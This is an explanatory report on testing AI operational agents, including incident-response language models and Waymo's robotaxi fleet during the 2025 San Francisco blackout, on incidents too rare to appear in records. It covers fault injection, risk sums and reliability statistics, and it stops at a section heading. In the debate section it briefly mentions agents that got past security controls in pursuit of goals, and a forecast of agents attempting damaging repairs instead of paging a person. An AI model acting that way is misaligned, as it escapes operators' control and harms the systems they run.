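# Testing operational AI agents on incidents too rare to appear in their training data

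## What operational agents do and why rare incidents are hard to test

Companies that run large computer systems keep engineers on call to diagnose and fix problems when an alert fires. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. An operational agent is an AI system that observes a running system and acts to keep it working or restore it. Most are language models with access to the system's logs, measurements and sometimes its controls. The term also covers software that steers physical machines, such as the driving software of the Waymo cars that a San Francisco blackout stalled.

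Agents face common problems every week, so operators soon learn how well the agents handle them. The most damaging incidents tend to be rare. An agent may have faced a given kind once or never, so its operators have little record to judge it by. Testers try to get the missing evidence by breaking systems on purpose, or simulating failures, and watching what the agent does. How much confidence these tests justify depends on what exactly is rare and which part of the risk they can measure.

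### One incident, from alert to repair

In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Sachin Malhotra, an engineer at the AI company, describes an ordinary case from a night on duty. Malhotra's team runs continuous integration, the system that automatically tests each change to the company's code. At 10pm a colleague reported that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Malhotra asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, which can read the team's logs, metrics and configuration changes. Claude traced the problem to a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. Someone had turned the flag on that morning, and Claude judged that it would be safe to turn it off again. The colleague turned it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the rules skipping the tests were gone and the error rate was back to normal.

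The company reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It starts each investigation by reading a log of incidents the team has already resolved, and adds to that log afterwards. Malhotra writes that Claude's first answer is not always right.

*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) divides the handling of an incident into detection, triage (sending it to the right team), diagnosis and mitigation. In Malhotra's case, people detected the incident and pulled the switch, while Claude diagnosed the problem and checked the result.

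### Faults, failures and who decides the answer

An incident occurs when a running system stops serving its users properly and someone or something must respond. Here the users were other engineers. An incident type is a group of incidents with the same root cause that call for the same kind of response, so another flag that silently switched off tests would cause a second incident of the same type.

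*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines the terms used here for causes and effects. A fault is the root cause, an error is the abnormal internal state it produces, and a failure is the loss of service that users see. The rules behind the flag were a fault, the shortened list of tests was an error, and the failure was that code went untested. A fault can be dormant, as these rules were until someone turned on the flag.

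Avižienis and colleagues call a fault the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. In root cause analysis, the search for the fault behind an observed failure, someone has to decide how far back to trace the causes. One engineer might blame the flag, while another might blame the review that let the rules through. Grading an agent therefore requires an oracle, a procedure for deciding whether the agent's diagnosis or repair was correct.

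Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault to observe how a system or an agent responds. It makes the oracle's job easier because the tester knows the right answer in advance. The result is a synthetic incident, made for training or testing, whereas a real incident arises in normal operation. *AIOpsLab*, by Chen, Shetty and colleagues, describes a test bed of this kind built around small working applications. In one exercise, the tester revokes an administrator's rights to a database in a hotel-booking application. The service that depends on the database then fills its logs with errors, and the agent has to trace these errors back to the database. If the task is to find the faulty service, the oracle compares the agent's answer with the correct name. If the task is to repair the fault, the oracle checks the whole system, because the agent may have fixed the database but broken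 something else.

They also inject cruder disturbances, such as overloading a processor. These test whether an agent can detect and locate a problem, but they have no deeper cause, so there is no root cause analysis to grade. Later test suites, such as *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), use separate oracles for diagnosis and repair.

### Three ways for an incident to be rare

Some incident types are rare but recorded. In one year of incidents at a Microsoft email service that delivers about 150 billion messages a day, Chen and colleagues found 27 caused by exhausted network ports and only two caused by a malicious attack through a remote administration tool. Testers can use the record of a rare incident to recreate the fault and inject it as often as the budget allows. But they may not bother, because a rare type has little effect on an average score. The diagnostic tool that Chen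 and colleagues built on GPT-4 scored 0.766 out of 1 when every incident counted equally, but 0.533 when every root-cause category did, because it did worse on categories with few incidents. GPT-4 is obsolete, but averaging over incidents hides rare types in the same way for any model.

Other incidents combine familiar faults in ways nobody has seen. For example, a server's hardware might fail while a software bug is spreading through another part of the system. Fifty known faults make 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible triples, so a tester can build any one combination but not all of them. An agent also can't simply apply the usual fix for each fault in turn. Restarting a stuck server is sensible unless the second fault has already disabled its backup.

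Other incident types have never been recorded. Testers can imagine some and inject them, but adding a type to a test suite makes it a recorded type, so the types that remain unrecorded are those no one has thought of.

New types of incident are common, at least in the records of a single service. In the Microsoft email data, 25% of incidents (163 of 653) had a root cause category that the engineers had not seen before. When a known category recurred, it did so within 20 days in 93.8% of cases. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) measured novelty by how relevant the closest past incident was, and gives a lower figure. It reports that 10.7% of incidents resembled no past incident, 18.8% had a close match, and the remaining 70% or so fell in between.

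In such counts, "new" means new to one organisation's files. One incident that had no precedent in the email tool's records was a full disk. The tool labelled it "I/O Bottleneck", close to the label the engineers later chose. A full disk is one of the most familiar faults in computing, and the training data for the tool's language model almost certainly included descriptions of hundreds of them.

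### Why nobody can check that an incident is unseen

Testing how an agent handles something new ideally requires an incident that is absent from its model's training data, but testers can seldom confirm this for a model trained on much of the web. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *CloudIR-Bench*, which uses 950 incident reports from the public status pages of five cloud services. They gave language models a report's title and a summary and asked for the root cause. In a sample they checked by hand, three of the models, none of them now near the frontier, were right 26.4% of the time. Tran and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the models were not reciting the reports from memory, but concede that they cannot rule it out because developers do not fully disclose their training data.

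That argument works only while scores stay low. If a stronger model named 90% of the causes, its score would be the same whether it had diagnosed them or remembered them.

Even if all the training data were disclosed, testers would struggle to confirm that a type of incident was absent from it. A textbook or a forum thread about another company's database may describe the same fault in different words, so a text search can miss it. A match would prove that the type was in the data, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Incidents recorded only in private reports are more likely to be absent, but this applies only to the details of the particular event, since the same type of incident may be described elsewhere.

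Agents also consult written records while they work. Claude has a log of past incidents at Anthropic, and *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, gives its agent 107 written playbooks and an archive of hundreds of past investigations. A tester who wants an unfamiliar incident has to control these records as well as the training data. In practice, a tester can only vary how much an incident differs from known ones, for example by moving a fault to an unusual component or pairing it with another fault, and measure how fast performance drops as the difference grows.

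### What a synthetic incident can measure

The risk from an agent's mistakes has several parts, and a simple sum separates them:

H = Σ (r × p × c) + R

H is the expected harm per year. The sum runs over all the incident types on a list. For each type, r is its yearly rate, p is the probability that the agent mishandles it, and c is how much more harm mishandling causes than a proper response would. R is the remainder, which covers types not on the list.

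Three invented types show how the sum behaves.

| Invented type | Rate per year | Probability of mishandling | Cost if mishandled | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disk | 200 | 2% | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Expired certificate | 10 | 10% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Database lost while its backups are corrupt | 0.02 (once in 50 years) | 50% | $50 million | $500,000 |

The total is $524,000, and 95% of it comes from an incident that most engineers at the company will never see. This agent mishandles about five of 210 incidents each year, a success rate of nearly 98%, and that rate would barely change even if it mishandled the database incident every time. Waiting for evidence does not help much either, because there is about a four in five chance that the rare incident never happens in ten years.

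With fault injection, testers can stage the lost database a hundred times on a copy of the system. If the agent fails in about half the runs, they know p to within roughly ten percentage points. If they then change the agent's instructions and bring p down to 10%, the expected yearly harm drops from $524,000 to $124,000. More live experience with full disks would not have produced this reduction.

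The hundred runs don't measure r, the rate at which the incident happens on its own, because the testers chose how many times to stage it. If the true rate were once in ten years, the original agent's expected harm from this type of incident alone would be $2.5 million a year, but the test results would have been the same. Rates have to come from records of real incidents or from an analysis of how the parts fail. The estimate of p applies to the real incident only to the extent that the staged one resembles it. Tests can measure only part of the cost, because a test copy can show how far the damage spreads but not how it would affect customers.

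Synthetic incidents give only indirect evidence about R. An agent that copes with many strange staged incidents may also cope with other strange ones, but we can only hope that its skill generalises this way. The 25% of new categories in the email data is a reason not to assume that R is small, although a count of incidents doesn't measure how much harm they do.

### Should an agent respond first?

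In August 2026 two engineers disagreed in public about how far to trust agents with this work. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, the software developer Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should be the first responders. He says that alert thresholds and rotas exist to ration human attention, and that agents make this rationing unnecessary. An agent would run thousands of small checks, close the false alarms, investigate several hypotheses about the real ones in parallel and fix what it can. It would page a human only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled. Tane expects most teams to refuse, and discloses that he is building a company, polylane, on the idea.

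Lorin Hochstein (2026) answered a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein treats operations work as a control problem, in which a controller must be complex to handle many different states of a system. That complexity also makes the controller harder for people to reason about. Hochstein expects agents to resolve many incidents, but eventually to face a hard one and attempt a repair that makes matters worse instead of paging someone. People would then join late and have to understand both the original problem and everything the agent has done to it, perhaps while the agent is still trying further repairs.

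Both expect agents to handle routine trouble well, but they disagree about what happens at the limits of the agents' competence. Tane's scheme works if the agent recognises a novel incident before acting on it. However, a novel incident can look ordinary. In one case from the Microsoft email service, the alert reported failed connections to a server. A machine had run out of network ports, but nothing in the alert indicated this. An agent that had fixed many connection failures in some other way could apply its usual fix with no sign that anything was unusual. A failure to page is then part of p. In Hochstein's scenario, c also varies, because a botched repair can do more harm than no repair.

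Neither Tane nor Hochstein has data on rare incidents. Tane suggests that teams start by giving an agent their noisiest alert and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. This is a fair test, but only of the most common type of incident. Hochstein bases a forecast on the record of complex control systems in aviation accidents and on a talk by OpenAI about agents that got past security controls in pursuit of their goals, but cites no case of an agent wrecking a repair. Tane has a good argument about the first two rows of the invented table, but the third is still open.

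Many teams have settled on a compromise in which the agent diagnoses the problem and a human decides what to do. At Kiro, Somarouthu reports, an alarm fired at 2:33 one Sunday morning and the agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had read-only access to the company's cloud accounts, and an engineer chose the response. Malhotra's incident went the same way. This arrangement prevents most of what Hochstein fears, but it requires a human to be awake and does not protect against a wrong diagnosis that the human believes. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates language models as superhuman at reading logs but says they still struggle to tell causation from correlation. An agent could easily blame a flag that someone had turned on the same morning, though that night the flag was the cause.

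In the DevOps Paradox episode *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Nawaz Dhandala, whose company OneUptime builds operational agents, says he would let them take over on-call duty today, with a human still reviewing each fix. The host, Darin Pope, doubts that agents will be fixing and shipping code without human involvement within the next few years.

Even an agent that always pages an engineer at the right moment may make a rare incident worse, because the engineer is out of practice. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, takes this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation removes the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them the abnormal cases. Kalache predicts that the average incident will get shorter and the complex ones much longer, but gives no measurements, and Kalache's employer,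 Rootly, has helped build outage simulations for engineers. The proposed remedy is for people to rehearse synthetic incidents too, as airline pilots regularly practise engine failures that many of them will never meet in the air.

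## The San Francisco blackout that stalled Waymo's cars

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had hundreds of cars in the affected area. Traffic lights without power were a familiar fault, though rarely on this scale, and the cars' software had a rule for them. It applied the rule thousands of times that day, but cars still stalled at junctions across the city, and one of them held up an ambulance.

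### From the fire to the suspension

The outage began at 1:09pm, according to the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric. It peaked about two hours later, at around 130,000 customers (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars were in the area at some point between noon and 11pm. It said that for the first few hours they crossed junctions where the traffic lights were out without notable trouble. At about 5pm the cars' requests for human help rose far above usual, and the staff who answer them fell behind. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55pm and resumed it the next day.

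Waymo cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the filing. Some cars stopped more than once, a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. News reports and city officials have described the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, which is nearly twice the number of cars in the area. Waymo says that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other 60 or so, someone had to retrieve the car. Waymo also says that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

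*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Reports were most frequent between 6pm and 8pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The agency thinks its count is too low because staff had more urgent work than logging stalled taxis.

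According to one entry, the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. That was more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests in Waymo's timeline, so the backlog can't explain every blocked street.

### How a cautious rule produced a backlog

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts first suspected the cars had lost their phone connection to the company. Three days after the fire, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gave a different explanation. A car that reaches a dark signal treats the junction as a four-way stop. Sometimes it first sends a request to a remote assistant, a person who can confirm that it is safe to proceed but does not drive the car, and it stays where it is until the answer comes. Waymo's cars crossed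 more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests came in a concentrated spike, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo's remote assistants ordinarily answer a car's request within seconds, according to a company letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo plans its staffing from how often requests come in by city and time of day, and from projected trips and mileage. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The actual frequency of requests is secret, and all seven driverless-vehicle companies that Markey's office asked for it refused, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

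This example uses invented numbers to show how such a queue behaves. Suppose 15 assistants are free to answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 30 requests a minute. The fleet normally sends 20 a minute. A car reaches each dark signal every five minutes, and half of these cars ask for confirmation, so each dark signal adds 0.1 requests a minute.

| Dark signals (invented) | Requests per minute | Answers possible per minute | Requests waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the next car |
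|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 | 30 | almost none | seconds |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | almost none | seconds |
| 200 | 40 | 30 | 300 | 10 minutes |
| 300 | 50 | 30 | 600 | 20 minutes |

The assistants can keep up with requests until 100 signals are dark. Beyond that, the backlog grows every minute until requests fall or more assistants arrive. With 50 dark signals, drivers and passengers notice nothing, and the only warning is that the assistants are busy 83% of the time instead of 67%. This would fit Waymo's statement that its confirmation rule had worked during smaller outages.

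A real queue would be messier. A stopped car sends no requests about junctions it has not reached, which slows the queue's growth, but it also obstructs other cars, which may then need help. Bryant Walker Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause far worse delays than the staff shortage alone.

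Queueing theory can handle sudden bursts if the planner includes them. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a remote support centre whose tasks arrive in large batches, and calculates how many staff it needs to keep the chance of overload below a chosen level. In the model, each batch comes from a single car, whose request goes to many assistants at once. A blackout produces a batch of requests from hundreds of cars, and the average demand for Saturdays at 5pm barely reflects it.

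### Why testing each junction would have missed it

In a common-cause failure, several parts fail at once from a single cause. Engineers often estimate the chance of parts failing together by multiplying their separate probabilities, which is valid only if the parts fail independently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 200 signals is dark for one hour in 10,000. If they failed independently, two particular signals would be dark together for one hour in 100 million, and all 200 practically never. But if a tenth of each signal's dark hours come from outages at a substation that feeds all of them, all 200 are dark together for one hour in 100,000, or about one hour every eleven years.

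In San Francisco, the traffic signals shared a power supply and Waymo's cars shared a pool of assistants. SFCTA reports that Waymo told the March hearing the surge in requests had also delayed hotline answers to first responders. The city therefore had to wait longer to get stuck cars moved, just as more cars were getting stuck.

A tester could take one car to each of the 200 dark junctions in turn, on the road or in a simulator, and every test would pass. Each time, the car would stop, send its request, get an answer within seconds and drive on, because the assistants would have almost nothing else to do. Running the tests 7,000 times would not reveal the overload. For the same reason, Waymo's 7,000 crossings are good evidence that its software can get through a dark junction, but weak evidence that the company can support a fleet in a blackout. A test can reveal the overload only if it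 includes many cars at once and a limited number of people to answer them.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the regulator in January that it had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that managers can act sooner. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which tells the cars why the signals are dark and reduces requests. At the hearing the company also described better training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, conceded that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. But KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Cooper could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges.

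If the region marker cut the share of cars that ask for confirmation from one in two to one in ten, the breaking point in the invented example would rise from 100 dark signals to 500. But the software would then decide more often without the human checks that Waymo had introduced out of caution.

The marker doesn't help with other kinds of trouble. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the city's Presidio district, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November the company paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Both events show that problems other than a blackout can stop a large part of a fleet at once, though neither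 shows that the blackout repair failed.

### Koopman's demand for proof

Waymo called the blackout a "unique challenge" because of its magnitude. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. He told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", saying that the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began having trouble. Missy Cummings, a former federal road-safety adviser, told Axios that the blackout was not an edge case, since California often loses power.

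These positions are closer than they sound, because an outage can be larger than any a company has met and still be easy to imagine beforehand. Two months before the fire, Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had published a paper urging regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. Smith says their call for emergency planning specifically covered overwhelmed remote assistants. Unlike an incident type that nobody has thought of, this was one that testers could have created by simulating a few hundred simultaneous instances of a known fault.

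In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman says that if a company handles a blackout badly, regulators should require "some sort of proof" that it would handle an earthquake properly. Waymo would then have to show that its fleet can cope, and critics would no longer have to wait for it to fail.

A company can't strictly prove that its system would cope with an earthquake, because nobody can stage one, but it can simulate some of the effects. It could send thousands of simulated requests to its assistants within a few minutes, cut the link to one of its support centres, and measure the waiting times. Koopman suggests mock disaster drills attended by city officials, and SFMTA wants exercises on paper and on the road, with requirements that grow with the size of the fleet. Such drills would show the load at which the support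 system fails. They would be a weaker test of an earthquake that also blocked roads and took down the phone network, unless the planners had included those problems.

The state has not yet settled the matter. Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the regulator's current proceeding needed to address. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), the first proposed decision in that proceeding, covers exemptions, permits, airports and vehicle design, and leaves the proceeding open.

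### When many agents ask for help at once

Smith's more general criticism is that Waymo may have treated each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. Photographs from the blackout showed Waymo cars blocking other Waymo cars. If assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a boxed-in car before the one blocking it, and the boxed-in car still can't move. Someone has to see the whole jam to choose the right order.

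The same problem applies to software agents that page an engineer when they are unsure. A data centre might have 200 agents, each looking after one service, and five engineers on call. If a cooling failure disrupts all 200 services and every agent correctly recognises that it does not understand the problem, each will page an engineer, as a test of its judgement would require. The five engineers then face 200 pages, and most of the services wait. The earlier sum for expected harm used a single probability of mishandling for each incident type. Here that probability depends on how many other agents need help at the same moment, so testing one agent with an attentive engineer underestimates it.

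A better test would inject one shared fault into many services and delay or withhold the human replies. The agent's behavior while it waits would then matter as much as its decision to ask. A car that pulls over to wait does far less harm than one that waits in a junction. A software agent may have a similar choice between leaving a service in a reduced but stable state and leaving a repair half finished.

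Agents can also group requests that have the same cause, so one human answer serves all of them. With Waymo's region marker, one decision that an area has lost power replaces hundreds of confirmations. But if someone marks the wrong area, or an engineer approves the wrong fix for 200 services, every agent that relies on the answer may make the same mistake at the same time.

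## How little failure-free testing proves: the 1993 argument about ultra-reliable software

Operators usually judge an agent by its record. A long run of incidents handled without a mistake is encouraging, but it proves less about reliability than most people expect. Two papers published in 1993 quantified this limit for the software that flies aircraft and protects industrial plants, and most of their argument applies to operational agents.

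### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent mishandles each incident with the same probability p, whatever happened in the others. Its chance of handling n incidents without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. An agent that mishandles one incident in 20 would get through 20 in a row about 36% of the time, so 20 clean incidents are hardly evidence against that rate. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject is the 95% upper bound, which solves

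(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column below applies it to the invented company from the earlier table of incident types, which has about 210 incidents a year.

| Incidents without a mistake | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time to collect them |
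|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 7 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 17 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 14 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 143 years |

One mistake among the 300 incidents would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Like any overall success rate, the bound does not show how an agent performs on rare types of incident. At this company, about one incident in 10,500 is a lost database with corrupt backups. An agent that mishandled every such incident and nothing else would meet the standard in the bottom row and still cost the company an expected $1 million a year.

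If an agent handled a staged database loss 300 times without failing, that would indicate a failure rate below 1% for that type of incident, provided the runs varied as much as real cases would. Repeating a single scenario 300 times would show only that the agent can handle that scenario.

### A billion hours of flight

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from a common requirement for airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This is less extravagant than it sounds. They point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that requirements of this kind prompted the original paper.

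By the rule of three, testers would need three billion failure-free hours to support a claim of less than one failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running day and night, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

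Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an assessor who starts out knowing almost nothing, the probability that software lasts another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. An assessor who tests for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million hours without failure must already believe in those odds before the test begins.

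Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do that. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Fleets have since grown, and 3,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in five months at the same pace. But real fleets are unlikely to keep up that pace, and the result would hold only for the software the cars were running during the test.

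Most operational agents can tolerate far more than one failure in a billion hours, and they act far less often than a flight computer. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could verify even an ultra-reliable system in 16 days if it received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. They set such cases aside because real-time control systems receive inputs much more often. An agent that responds to incidents does receive inputs infrequently, although each test takes longer. If each staged incident took 14 minutes, about as long as Claude takes to post a first analysis at Anthropic, 100 copies of an agent could work through 30,000 incidents in three days.

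A company with enough computing power can therefore run the tests. Making them a fair sample of future incidents and grading 30,000 repairs correctly are much harder. Importance sampling and extrapolation from the worst results of a small test can cut the number of runs, but both still require knowing which distribution the tests represent.

### Repairs and second opinions

Reliability improves as testers fix the faults they find, but ever more slowly, because the faults that show up most often are fixed first. In tests of a military-style command and control system cited by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time by the 40th failure and 1,054 by the 130th. This less than fourfold improvement took nearly twelve times as much testing. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error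 only once in 5,000 years of running. No tester would find any particular one of these faults, but a system with 5,000 of them would suffer one such error a year.

A fix can also add a new fault, and only another long clean run would show that it hadn't. The same is true of replacing an agent's model or rewriting its instructions. Some agents also change themselves. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a playbook and a small detection program after each incident it resolves. Across 11 test applications, this memory cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52%. But such an agent has changed by its 300th incident, so the rule of three, which assumes a constant p, doesn't strictly apply. Its failure rate has probably fallen on familiar faults but could have risen on new ones, since, as Li and colleagues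 note, incidents with similar symptoms can have unrelated causes.

Another strategy is to have several systems check each other. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, a majority will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that verifying the independence would take as long as testing the three-in-a-trillion claim directly. They also cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so even programs written in isolation tend to fail on the same ones.

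The effect can be large. Suppose 2% of incidents are hard, and each of two agents mishandles a random half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each agent then fails on 1% of incidents. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one incident in 10,000, but here both fail on one in 200. A second agent that reviews the first one's repairs is still worth having, but an operator who multiplies the two failure rates will underestimate how often both fail by a factor of 50. The hard incidents probably include most of the rare ones.

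Littlewood and Strigini's preferred solution is to design systems that don't need ultra-reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate protection. The equivalent for an agent might be a simple lock that stops it from deleting the last good backup. The lock leaves p unchanged but limits the damage a mistake can do.

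### Starting from what is already known

Assessors usually know something about an agent before they test it, such as how earlier versions performed or that its developer tests carefully. This evidence can shorten testing, but a Bayesian calculation normally requires a full prior distribution, which assigns probabilities across all possible failure rates, and nobody's knowledge is detailed enough to specify one.

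Conservative Bayesian inference requires less of the assessor, who states only the beliefs they can defend. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the method then uses the least favourable result from all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs.

For example, an assessor might be 80% sure that an agent's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and want to be 95% sure that it is no higher than 1%. The least favourable prior puts the 80% at exactly 0.1% and the remaining 20% just above 1%, since a bad agent is hardest to detect when it is only just bad. After n clean incidents, the assessor's confidence is at least

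0.8 × 0.999^n / (0.8 × 0.999^n + 0.2 × 0.99^n)

This reaches 95% after 173 clean incidents, compared with about 300 under the rule of three (which uses a slightly different sense of "95%"). An assessor who starts out 90% sure needs 83 clean incidents, while one who starts out 50% sure needs 326, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the amount of testing needed.

The record of earlier versions could justify the 80% belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time, with no other information, is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three earlier versions of the agent that all met the 0.1% standard would therefore justify a belief of 80%. But showing that a single version met it takes about 3,000 clean incidents, so the assessor would need evidence from about 9,000 incidents to save 127 tests. That is worthwhile if the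 earlier versions have already handled those incidents in live service. The calculation also assumes that the new version resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use the method to derive the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future, instead of a failure rate. But a cautious prior doesn't protect an assessor who wrongly treats the tests as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Incidents are often strongly correlated.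 At the Microsoft email service that Chen and colleagues studied, one network problem caused 22 incidents within a week. An agent that solved the first would probably have solved the other 21, so the 22 incidents amount to little more than one test.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A clean record is weak evidence of how an agent will handle types of incident it has never faced. The total probability of all the types not yet observed is called the missing mass. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate it and credited the method to Alan Turing.

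We can estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new type by picking one at random from a record of 400 and pretending it hasn't happened yet. It would be new only if none of the other 399 incidents shared its type, so its type must appear exactly once in the record. If 60 types appear exactly once, the chance of picking one of them is 60/400, or 15%. The next real incident is in almost the same position as the one we picked, so it has about a 15% chance of being a new type.

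The algebra confirms this. If a type has probability q, the chance that it is absent from the first n − 1 incidents and then appears as the nth is q(1 − q)^(n−1). The chance that it appears exactly once among n incidents is n times that, because it could fall in any of the n positions. Adding up the first probability over all types gives the expected missing mass after n − 1 incidents, and adding up the second gives the expected number of types seen exactly once. The expected missing mass is therefore the expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by n. With 400 incidents, chance alone could move the estimate by about five percentage points either way.

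In the Microsoft email data, 25% of incidents had new root-cause categories, a figure related to a Good-Turing estimate but calculated differently. Chen and colleagues appear to count an incident as new when its category occurs for the first time. If their records began empty, the 163 new incidents are the first occurrences of every category seen that year. The count would then overstate the chance of novelty at the end of the year, because almost every incident counts as new when there are few earlier records. Good's method uses the number of categories that occurred exactly once. Chen and colleagues' ten example categories all occurred at least twice, so at most 153 of the 163 occurred once, and the estimate can be no higher than 23%. If 100 categories occurred once, the estimate would be 15%.

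*TSGuard* (2025), a newer study of incidents in AI workloads on Microsoft's Azure cloud, uses a different measure. It calculates a recurrence rate by dividing the incidents in each category by the number of distinct fault types. The same division gives about four incidents per category in the email data. An operator can infer little about the missing mass from an average of four. If 100 types each occur four times, the estimated missing mass is zero. If 75 of them occur once and the other 25 occur 13 times each, the average is still four but the estimate is 19%.

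Bursts also distort the estimate. Suppose the 400 incidents came from only 200 separate events, because many were repeats within a few days. If 40 types that seemed to recur had occurred in only one event, a total of 100 types would have occurred in exactly one event, and the chance that the next event is of a new type would be 100/200, or 50%. An operator who wants to know how often the agent will face a new problem should use this higher figure.

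Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass wouldn't measure harm. If the invented company had never lost its database, that type of incident would add only about 0.01% to the missing mass, despite being the most harmful.

### When the mix of incidents changes

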